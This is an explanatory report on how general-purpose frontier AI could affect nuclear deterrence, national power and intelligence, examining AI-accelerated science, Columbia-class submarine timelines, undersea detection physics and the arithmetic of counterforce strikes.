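# How general-purpose frontier AI could change deterrence, the resources of national power, and what states know about each other

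## What are deterrence, national power and situational awareness, and why might one technology affect all three?

States protect themselves from one another by threatening force (deterrence), building the wealth and industry that force depends on (national power), and finding out what their rivals have and intend (intelligence, or situational awareness). Scholars of international security have mostly studied these separately. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to connect them, because a general-purpose model that writes software may also help to design a sensor, run a supply network or interpret a rival's behaviour. Experts disagree widely about how large the effects will be.

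### Deterrence

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack. One way is to threaten a punishment that the rival would find unacceptable. In January 1954 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would rely on massive retaliation, at places of its own choosing, instead of trying to match communist armies wherever they advanced. The threat was meant to prevent an invasion from starting, and would have done little to stop an army already on the move.

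Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, but denial in one place can move the attack to another. France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its German border, to deter an attack there. It worked in the narrow sense that the German army of 1940 sent its main thrust around the forts, through the Ardennes forest.

Nuclear punishment also requires that the weapons survive long enough to be used. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The United States gained an especially durable form of it in November 1960, when the submarine USS *George Washington* went on patrol with sixteen nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had no good way to find the submarine. A counterforce strike, an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them, is hard to plan against a submarine the attacker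 cannot locate. Whether AI could help locate one depends largely on physics.

Crisis stability exists when neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. It was missing in June 1967, when Egypt and Israel each had an air force that could do great damage once airborne but was easy to destroy on the ground. Whoever struck first would probably win the air war. Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours.

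All of this depends on what leaders believe, which is not always true. Artificial general intelligence is AI that can do most valuable tasks at or above human level. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that even if such a system could never make a disarming first strike work, the fear that a rival was close to having one might provoke a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects the rival to be stronger later. Mueller also notes that punishing an attack requires knowing who carried it out, which may be unclear after a covert cyberattack or act of sabotage.

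### National power and situational awareness

The resources of national power are the people, money, industry, energy, materials and technical knowledge that let a state raise and sustain its forces, and often get its way without using them. The list changes with technology. Britain had plenty of coal for its warships but almost no oil, which gave ships more speed and range. In 1914 the government bought a controlling share in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure a supply, giving the Royal Navy a direct stake in Persia. AI may add compute to the list, meaning the chips and running time available for building and using models.

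State situational awareness is a government's ability to perceive, understand and anticipate events that affect its security. Intelligence services rely largely on indicators and warnings, the observable signs that a threat is forming, such as troop trains or bombers leaving their usual bases. Their assessments can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had helped show that it had only a few, and that the United States was ahead.

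Better knowledge calmed American fears in that case, but it need not always have that effect. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four staff members of the AI company OpenAI, points out that poor awareness can frighten a state into striking early or lull it into missing a slow change. It adds that good awareness can tempt a state into a war it now feels sure of winning.

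### Why general technologies can matter more than weapons

Pruet and colleagues argue that general-purpose advances and long-run economic change have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. They begin with the marine chronometer, a clock that keeps accurate time at sea. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time at a home port and observes local noon can calculate longitude from the difference. A clock that is four minutes off misplaces the ship by a full degree, about 60 nautical miles at the equator. Once clockmakers had solved the problem in the eighteenth century, captains could find distant coasts reliably, and countries that had been safe from European navies gradually became vulnerable to them. Pruet and colleagues describe the chronometer as an invention for commercial navigation, which slightly oversimplifies its origins, since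 naval captains joined London merchants in the petition that led Parliament to offer its longitude prize in 1714. The chronometer was not a weapon, but it helped ships bring their guns to more distant coasts.

The electric telegraph is the other case, and perhaps the more useful one here, because it affected force, resources and knowledge. Pruet and colleagues mention its use for near-real-time command. In the opening weeks of the war of 1866, the Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, stayed in Berlin and used the telegraph to direct the separate armies that later converged on the Austrians in Bohemia. The telegraph also made other countries dependent on Britain. Undersea cables needed specialised ships and gutta-percha, a tree gum from Southeast Asia, and British firms dominated the business, so other countries' messages often travelled over British lines. This dependence helped Britain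 learn what other states were planning. In August 1914 it cut Germany's overseas cables, which pushed German traffic onto routes that British codebreakers could tap. One result was the interception of the Zimmermann telegram of 1917, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

Such inventions plausibly matter so much because a general technology raises the output that pays for all weapons and appears in many places at once, whereas a new weapon invites a specific counter. The nuclear bomb is an obvious exception, a single class of weapon that reordered world politics and gave rise to much of the vocabulary above. The cases were also picked with hindsight, since few people write about the general inventions that left the balance of power unchanged. And an invention does not automatically reward the country that made it; theories of who profits focus largely on how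 fast firms, ministries and armed forces adopt it. History therefore gives good reason to look for AI's effects outside weapons, but very little guidance on their size.

### Frontier AI and what it can do

Armed forces have used narrow AI for years. An image-recognition model, for example, learns from pictures that people have labelled, then labels new ones as "tank" or "truck". This can be valuable in war, but the model can do nothing else. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can plan, reason and act across many fields. The same model can write code, translate an intercepted message, compare supply routes and draft a negotiating position. Pruet and colleagues consider only these broader systems and exclude image recognition and the last stages of targeting, though they add that the boundary is blurring as general models take over specialised jobs.

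They explain the shift by two lessons from recent research. The first is that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, will solve any problem on which people can measure success, given enough data and computing power. The second, which surprised many researchers, is that a great deal of what humans do by thinking consists of such problems. Since autumn 2024, developers have also built models that can use more computation to reason before they answer, and a task that is impossible at low effort may become possible at high effort. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much its user is willing to spend on computation. This matters for security because it makes those abilities harder to judge from outside.

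In December 2026, the best public models can complete, about half the time, checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capability. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR now estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an earlier study, found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Developers run the models, singly or in large teams, as agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through a long series of actions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, five points above the previous high (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart,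 *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos, which lacks Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, only to organisations it has approved. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released at all.

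The 27 hours refer to how long a task would take a person, which is a measure of its difficulty, and not to how long a model can run unattended. METR's established tests consist mostly of self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Few problems in statecraft are of this kind, and models do less well on messier work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models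 still reach "borderline above the bar" on such design work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long those horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its own research work and found the extrapolated task lengths 33 times too long at an 80% success rate. If AI remains stronger in code, mathematics and engineering than in political judgement, effects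 that depend on those technical skills should reach international security sooner than effects that depend on political judgement.

### Three pathways

Pruet and colleagues sort the possible effects into three pathways: AI could change the ability to project force, and so deterrence; the resources essential for national power; and the ability to understand the competitive environment. The pathways share a small set of general functions that every government performs and that AI might improve, chiefly scientific research, situational awareness, planning, forecasting and the efficient use of resources.

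Undersea sensing, one of their examples, shows how one use of AI could affect all three. If AI speeds up research on detecting submarines, a state that relies on hidden submarines for its second strike becomes less secure. If the research takes enormous amounts of compute, the country with more chips is likely to get the detector first. And if most of the work happens inside a data centre, with no trial ships for a satellite to photograph, the other side may learn of it late, or may suspect it when it isn't happening. That suspicion also affects deterrence, because it gives the other side a reason to act before it is too late.

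The paper singles out one uncertainty for each pathway: whether AI will markedly speed up the science that matters for deterrence, how differences in computing capacity between nations turn into differences in power, and whether AI will shorten the time that secrets last. Pruet and colleagues want to identify the technical unknowns that AI developers could help reduce, not to settle these questions or predict dates. They set aside AI's effect on human perception and trust, though they call it central to the subject. This is a sizeable omission because so much in this field depends on what leaders believe.

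The paper draws on earlier studies and on interviews with 18 named people, including Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy; Colin Kahl, a former Under Secretary of Defense; H. R. McMaster, a former National Security Advisor; and Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Such interviews can show what worries experienced officials and where their organisations get stuck, but not how likely the feared outcomes are. The paper's main text doesn't give the questions asked or how many people held each view. All the interviewees come from American institutions, though deterrence depends just as much on what people in Beijing and Moscow think. One of them, Aaron Chatterji, is OpenAI's own chief economist, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion that governments should work more closely with AI companies. None of the interviewees expressed confidence in predicting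 the outcome. Parts of the paper have also aged quickly. For example, in February 2026 it still treated AI's capacity for truly novel discovery as an open question.

Other institutions divide the subject differently. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), published by the American think tank RAND, sorts possible futures by who controls the technology and suggests that AI could itself become a geopolitical actor. The collection by Kreps and colleagues, commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, centres on the race to build such systems. Its contributors disagree about whether the danger lies in the speed of that race or in a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead. These views are not fully independent of OpenAI's paper, since RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and one of the collection's editors, Michael Horowitz, were among the paper's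 18 interviewees.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal argues that the outcome depends on how far the technology improves, and that the leading AI companies are powers in their own right. The OpenAI framework misses this second point because it treats states as the actors and AI companies mainly as sources of technical advice. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Segal also recounts how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran.

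## Could AI speed up science faster than defence plans can follow?

Armed forces use their most important weapons for decades after ordering them. The US Navy expects its new Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles into the 2080s, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Requests $65.8B to Build 34 Ships*. Whether such a purchase proves sound depends partly on what sensors and codebreakers can do sixty years from now, and planners usually assume that science will advance at roughly its historical rate. If AI raises that rate sharply, a weapon could become obsolete early in its life, and its owner might need decades to replace it.

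Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, compare defence planning to two clocks that have so far kept pace with each other. One marks how fast a state develops its own forces, and the other how fast science gives its enemies new options. The first clock is very slow. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. The second was slow too, because research depended on scarce experts, large budgets and years of work. Generous and colleagues add that these needs made research partly visible to rivals, which helped stability. Pruet is also the lead author of the OpenAI paper, so the two papers are not independent.

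To show how much AI can speed up science, Generous and colleagues compare AI results in three fields with what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have predicted. In a regular competition to predict protein shapes, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that pace, the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached in 2020 would have taken until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that better hardware alone would not have brought until 2045. And an AI system predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, when older methods were finding about 2,500 a year.

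These are real advances, but measuring them in years of progress overstates them. The weather model learned from decades of records that conventional models had helped to produce, so it could not have been built before them. Early on, outside laboratories had made only 736 of the structures that the materials system predicted. All three fields also had plenty of public data and an easy way to score answers. Submarine detection has much less public data, and its answers are harder to score, because navies keep their best recordings secret.

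### The Columbia-class arithmetic

Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old rate. They conclude that before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines first deploys, science would be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

The Navy wants to buy the last ten Columbia-class boats at one a year from fiscal year 2026 to 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). Boats four to eight should arrive from 2032 to 2036, about five years after purchase, as reported in Naval News' *U.S. Navy goes All In on Submarines in Released Shipbuilding Plan*. At that rate, the twelfth boat would arrive in about 2040. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track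 for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) gives the service life as 42 years, so the twelfth boat would retire in about 2082. A century of progress after 2030 would take science to the point it would have reached in 2130 at the old pace, 48 years after that retirement. Any delay to the boat would widen the gap, because each extra year would bring another ten years of progress at the old pace.

The weak point is the factor of ten, which Pruet and colleagues assume for illustration. It matches a goal they quote from Microsoft's chief executive, to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, but that goal isn't evidence that science will speed up this much. A smaller factor would still matter. Science would need to advance at about 5.2 times the old rate to reach the level otherwise expected in 2082 by the time the last boat is delivered. At twice the old rate, it would reach that level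 in 2056, 16 years into the boat's 42-year service.

How much a century of research would improve submarine detection also depends on physics. If a submarine's signal is too faint at long range, more research may not help. AI could also speed up work on quieter submarines, although a navy can replace a sensor or its software much sooner than a hull. Planners had already considered that detection might improve. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review, which called submarines on patrol "virtually undetectable" at present but promised to hedge against better methods of hunting them.

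Meanwhile, in July 2026 the Pentagon ordered five more Columbia-class boats as part of $76.6 billion in submarine contracts, according to Seapower Magazine's *US Sub Building to Advance Under New $76.6B Contracts* (2026).

### Four advances that could upset deterrence

Pruet and colleagues give four examples of disruptive advances, all from active fields where they think at least some progress is likely in the next few decades.

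The first is stealth materials, such as coatings that absorb radar waves. These weaken an aircraft's radar echo, so a defender notices it later or not at all. That weakens deterrence by denial, because an attacker has a better chance of getting through. It also cuts warning time, which may lead a state to doubt that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack. But the same coating could strengthen deterrence by punishment if a state used it to hide the bombers it keeps for retaliation.

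Undersea sensing is more one-sided. Navies mostly listen for submarines, but a steel hull also slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, can be used to build very sensitive magnetic detectors, but the ones available today must be kept very cold. A material that worked at higher temperatures would make it easier to deploy many detectors at sea. Researchers are using generative AI to look for one, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in February 2026. If a rival could reliably track a state's missile submarines, that state would lose its most secure second-strike force and might feel pressure to use the missiles early in a crisis.

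A state that breaks a rival's codes could forge messages as well as read them, and forgery could be the greater danger. A commander who suspects that an enemy can send convincing false orders may distrust real ones, including an order to stand down. Pruet and colleagues therefore list misperception and escalation as risks alongside the loss of secrets. They are particularly concerned that AI's improving ability in mathematics and algorithms could threaten even the newer codes designed to resist quantum computers.

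Better batteries would let drones stay out longer. Drones cheap enough to lose help a defender watch a coast and attack an invasion fleet, which strengthens denial. Longer endurance would also help an attacker follow mobile missile launchers or search for submarines.

These advances differ widely in how much work remains after the discovery. A codebreaking algorithm is close to usable once someone has written it down and checked it. A new battery needs a factory, and a stealth coating has to withstand heat, salt water and routine maintenance. Undersea sensing lies in between. Better analysis of data from existing sensors could arrive as a software update, but a new network of magnetic detectors would require ships, cables and sea trials.

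### What AI discovered in 2026

The year's most striking result came in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years nobody knew whether they could break down, meaning that speeds in a smoothly moving fluid would grow without limit. In September an internal OpenAI system proved that they can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the system's agents, about 10,000 of them working at once, reached the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

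People still gave the agents a good deal of direction. OpenAI's staff began the effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, the staff moved more agents onto Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also passed useful ideas between groups of agents.

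Generous and colleagues had imagined a kind of "scientific strip-mining", in which AI makes huge numbers of cheap attempts at a problem whose answers are cheap to check. They estimate that six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might produce one promising idea for a codebreaking method in a year, at a total of $1.44 million in salaries. By their estimate, AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, so even ideas with a tiny chance of success would be worth trying. But OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). AI saved an enormous amount of time on this very hard problem, but it was not cheap. A state would still gladly pay millions for a comparable advance in codebreaking.

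The proof is also limited to an idealised fluid under a specially constructed force. It does not show how to make a submarine quieter, although submarine designers use the same equations.

In biology, how much AI can speed up science usually depends on experiments. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a drug to treat dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness, and then interpreted results from experiments that people carried out. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and a similar Google DeepMind system reviewed literature, generated hypotheses and analysed data in hours, work that would take a research team weeks or months. The drug is still only a candidate, and clinical trials take years, partly because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients.

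### Why faster design does not mean equally fast weapons

The first Columbia-class submarine, USS *District of Columbia*, shows how much of a weapons programme lies outside research. Its design was settled long before the spring of 2026, but Gossrow quotes the programme's director, Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, as saying that the remaining hours of work would have taken about four years at the pace from February to April. By November the shipyard was working nearly 2.5 times faster and again aiming for delivery in 2028. It sped up by running round-the-clock shifts, raising wages, improving facilities and working more closely with suppliers. Earlier delays had come largely from late parts. The Congressional Research Service cites a Navy assessment that the bow would be 13 months late, and turbine generators due in November 2021 were not expected until early 2025. About 70% of the critical suppliers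 for US submarines are the only source of what they make.

Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how such work limits the benefit of AI. If AI makes a share *f* of a programme *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole programme runs 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times faster. Suppose that design takes 30% of a programme's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Design then takes 3% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the programme runs about 1.4 times faster. Even if AI could do the design instantly, the programme would still need 70% of its original time. But if AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole programme runs about 3.6 times faster.

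The table's last column applies the same limit to undersea sensing research from 2030. It gives the year the field would reach the level that, at the old pace, it would have reached in 2082, when the last Columbia-class boat should retire.

| Share of work made ten times faster | Speed-up of the whole | Length of a 20-year programme | Year science reaches the 2082 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 14.6 years | 2068 |
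| 50% | 1.8 times | 11 years | 2059 |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5.6 years | 2045 |
| 100% | 10 times | 2 years | 2035 |

For a whole field to move ten times faster, almost everything in it must speed up, including building instruments and testing them at sea. Even if AI did the rest instantly, no more than a tenth of the work could continue at the old pace. Pruet and colleagues' scenario therefore looks extreme for undersea sensing, though not for cryptography. But a field that sped up only half of its work would still reach the 2082 level when the last submarine was less than twenty years old.

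The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, and they may not be. Good simulations can replace some physical tests, and engineers can use AI to look for designs that are easier to build. Some programmes also stall because builders start before the design is finished. A 2026 review of troubled American shipbuilding by GAO, Congress's auditor, lists finishing designs before construction among the proposed remedies. The Navy turned away from its Constellation-class frigate in 2025 after exercising contract options worth more than $3 billion. AI might well have helped more with finishing that ship's design than it could with a turbine that is delivered late.

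Faster design can lengthen the queue for testing. If AI lets a laboratory produce ideas ten times faster but test them no faster, most of the new ideas will wait, although the laboratory can choose better ones to test. Saving scientists time may not help much either. If AI saved each of them seven hours in a 40-hour week, they would have time for about a fifth more work, far less than a tenfold gain. Google DeepMind's own staff expect testing to become the bottleneck. The company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

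### Does science as a whole speed up?

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that even if AI helps individual scientists, science as a whole may not benefit. One of their worries, which Pruet and colleagues quote, is that AI can make good predictions from a wrong theory, so people keep believing it. In the same way, astronomers who believed that everything went round the Earth could still predict the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to their orbits. In defence, a model trained on sonar recordings could find submarines reliably in familiar waters without anyone understanding why, then fail against a new type of submarine.

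Optimists reply that AI can clear the obstacles that hold up whole fields. Kohli, in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, cites protein folding and new materials as fields where this has happened, though he works at Google DeepMind, which built the systems. Generous and colleagues offer a more general mechanism. They cite Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who found that important materials discoveries came more than 50% later on average when the people who knew the relevant ideas were several contacts apart. A model familiar with all the relevant fields could connect the ideas without waiting for those people to meet.

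Good measurements of the overall effect are scarce. One of the best-known studies, posted in November 2024 by MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported that AI had greatly increased the output of industrial scientists. The following May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Scientists' use of AI has grown, however. Aiken (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% in 2024, but only 22% of the American respondents expected AI to improve the quality of their work.

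The evidence of 2026 settles one part of this argument by showing that AI can, within days, make important discoveries that had eluded human experts for decades. The worry that wrong theories can produce useful predictions also matters little in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. Kapoor and Narayanan's larger point about science as a whole remains open, because a proof found in days is weak evidence about fields where progress depends on how fast experiments can be done.

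Defence planners should worry first about protections that a rival could defeat with mathematics or software alone. Encryption is the clearest example. Submarines will probably stay hidden for longer, unless existing sensors already pick up their traces and navies just lack a way to recognise them.

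## Could AI let one state destroy another's nuclear forces?

A nuclear attack on another nuclear power is suicidal unless the attacker can prevent retaliation. It could try to find and destroy every enemy weapon, disable the command network that would order a launch, or intercept the missiles that survive. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace distinguish these three routes in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. They believe AI could help with all three but probably won't make any state nearly certain of preventing retaliation, as it would need to be. An attacker could also combine the routes, since better missile defences would let it miss a few weapons in its first strike.

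### Why submarines are hard to find

Seawater hides submarines because it conducts electricity. A radar wave that enters the sea sets up small electric currents that turn its energy into heat, so the wave fades almost completely within centimetres. Very low-frequency radio reaches several metres down, so navies can send orders to a submarine that trails an antenna near the surface. But to find a submarine from far away, they mostly have to listen for it.

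Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the sound of a submarine's machinery and propeller. Low-frequency sound can travel very far in the deep ocean. Cold slows sound and pressure speeds it up, so it moves slowest at a middle depth, between the warm surface water and the high-pressure deep water. Sound waves bend towards that depth and stay near it, losing little energy to the surface or the seabed. The centre of this channel is roughly 600 to 1,200 metres down at middle latitudes, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). The US Navy placed the hydrophones of its SOSUS network to exploit this channel.

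A sonar can detect a submarine when

*source level − transmission loss − background noise + processing gain > detection threshold*

with every term in decibels. The source level is the loudness of the submarine, the transmission loss is how much its sound weakens on the way, and the processing gain is how well the equipment separates that sound from the noise. AI can increase the gain. Where sound spreads equally in all directions, 6 extra decibels double the range at which the sonar works. But a new submarine that is 6 decibels quieter cancels the improvement, and so does a sea that is 6 decibels noisier.

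In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Eli Sanchez, a research fellow at Harvard, assessed whether quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics or AI might tip this balance. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection. He calls the improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades.

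AI can help with passive sonar because navies already record more sound than people can analyse. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), argues in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but struggle to sort through the messy data. A model trained on recordings might detect a faint pattern that an operator would miss.

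Even with better software, searches for submarines would produce false alarms. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that any detector must trade missed submarines against false contacts, and that fluctuating noise limits how far algorithms can improve this trade-off. Suppose a navy searches 40 million square kilometres of ocean in squares of 100 square kilometres. If its software wrongly reports a submarine in one square in a thousand, each sweep produces 400 false contacts, when perhaps ten submarines are actually there. A stricter detection threshold would produce fewer false contacts but miss more of the quiet submarines. Stefanick adds that the range of passive detection seems to be shrinking despite better processing, and that nuclear submarines have become so quiet that they occasionally collide.

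### Other sensors and underwater drones

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. Stefanick expects navies to rely on it more as submarines get quieter. But the pulse reveals the transmitter's location to anyone nearby, and submarine builders use coatings that absorb some of the sound.

Magnetic detectors have a much shorter reach. The magnetic disturbance from a steel hull weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the range takes eight times the sensitivity. The defence site Warrior Maven puts the range of an ordinary detector at a few hundred metres and cites an estimate that a superconducting one might reach 6 kilometres. Even at that range, a navy would need more than 350,000 detectors to cover 40 million square kilometres. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine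 Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an MIT undergraduate thesis, concludes that quantum magnetic sensors may improve detection but are unlikely to upset deterrence because of noise. Navies can also reduce a hull's magnetism, so researchers also study the weak magnetic field of a vessel's wake. *Vessel Length Estimation from Magnetic Wake Signature* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate a vessel's length from that field.

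A nuclear submarine cannot hide the antineutrinos that its reactor emits. These particles pass through the sea almost unhindered, but they pass through detectors almost as easily, which makes them hard to detect. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) reconsiders using them to find submarines in light of better detectors. An earlier study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, had reached a rather negative conclusion.

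Underwater drones could carry sensors closer to their targets, but a submerged drone can't send video by radio as one in the air can. It has to come up to transmit or use sound, which carries far less data and may reveal its position. In *AI below the waterline* (Brookings, 2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor accept that the AI revolution is real but conclude that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), they argue that physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs", which link many sensors and weapons, so stealth will matter more underwater than connectivity.

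Distance is also a problem for drones. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Jones says that crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up much of a drone's space, energy and computing power. China paraded two very large underwater drones in September 2025, but Jones says outsiders cannot really know whether they are operational. Better AI would let a drone decide more for itself and report less often, but it would do little to extend the drone's battery life.

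Some experts expect much faster change. In an article for City St George's, David Stupples predicts that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as radar made the skies. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. It also quotes RUSI's Edward Black and Kaushal, who note that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the target's sound. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China wants to make the ocean transparent but cannot yet do so. The Hoover Institution says a revolution is possible in the late 2030s and 2040s if engineers can overcome substantial obstacles.

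People who buy submarines need more than a forecast that the boats will be safe for "the coming decades." Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, but the last Columbia-class boat should serve until about 2082.

### Hiding, decoys and geography

The owner of a submarine can also make the search harder. Hudson Institute analyst Bryan Clark suggests sending out small drones that imitate a submarine's tones, along with noisemakers that drown out both real submarines and imitations. These would exploit a weakness in AI sonar, because a model trained to recognise faint submarine sounds may also react to a faint recording of one. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. He argues that AI may improve deception enough to act as a "fog of war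 machine", which would help nuclear deterrence hold.

Geography also tends to favour the defender. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Chinese and Russian ones are easier to hear and stay closer to home, in areas called bastions, where aircraft, mines and attack submarines can protect them. Stefanick argues that a state can install and maintain new sensors far more easily in its own waters than across a distant ocean, so the same technology should protect submarines more than it threatens them.

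This protection has failed before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal this way. But the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, and a modern navy could be slow too if its rival improved only its software.

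### How certain would the attacker have to be?

Finding most of the submarines is much easier than finding all of them. If an attacker has a 95% chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, its chance of locating all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the chance for each is 99%, the chance of locating all ten rises to about 90%. The table shows how much this chance depends on the number of submarines at sea.

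| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all 4 at sea | Chance of locating all 10 at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |

Treating the ten searches as independent is a simplification. If every miss had the same cause, such as a decoy that the software could not recognise, an attacker with a 95% chance of finding each submarine might find all ten 95% of the time and miss all ten the rest of the time. By Winter-Levy's figures, one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single miss could be catastrophic.

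The table also shows why small nuclear powers are more vulnerable. Britain relies entirely on submarines and normally keeps one on patrol, so an attacker would only need to find that one and strike the others in port.

Locating a submarine once isn't enough, because it keeps moving. At 5 knots, it could be anywhere in an area of about 270 square kilometres an hour after the last sighting, and in an area larger than England after a day. An attacker has to know where every submarine is at the same moment and destroy them all before any crew receives an order to fire.

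### Mobile launchers on land

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can leave their garrisons in a crisis and hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. AI is better suited to this search than to the search at sea. Radar works on land, and synthetic aperture radar can produce detailed images, even at night or through cloud, by combining the echoes a satellite collects along its path. A model can then compare thousands of these images with known launchers, some of which have appeared in public parades.

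The main difficulty is the time between images. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be 10 kilometres away after ten minutes and 60 kilometres away after an hour, which makes the area to search up to 36 times larger. More satellites shorten this interval, and AI shortens the time needed to study each image. Winter-Levy notes that most unclassified studies assume the attacker would then bombard the remaining area with nuclear weapons, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads per launcher.

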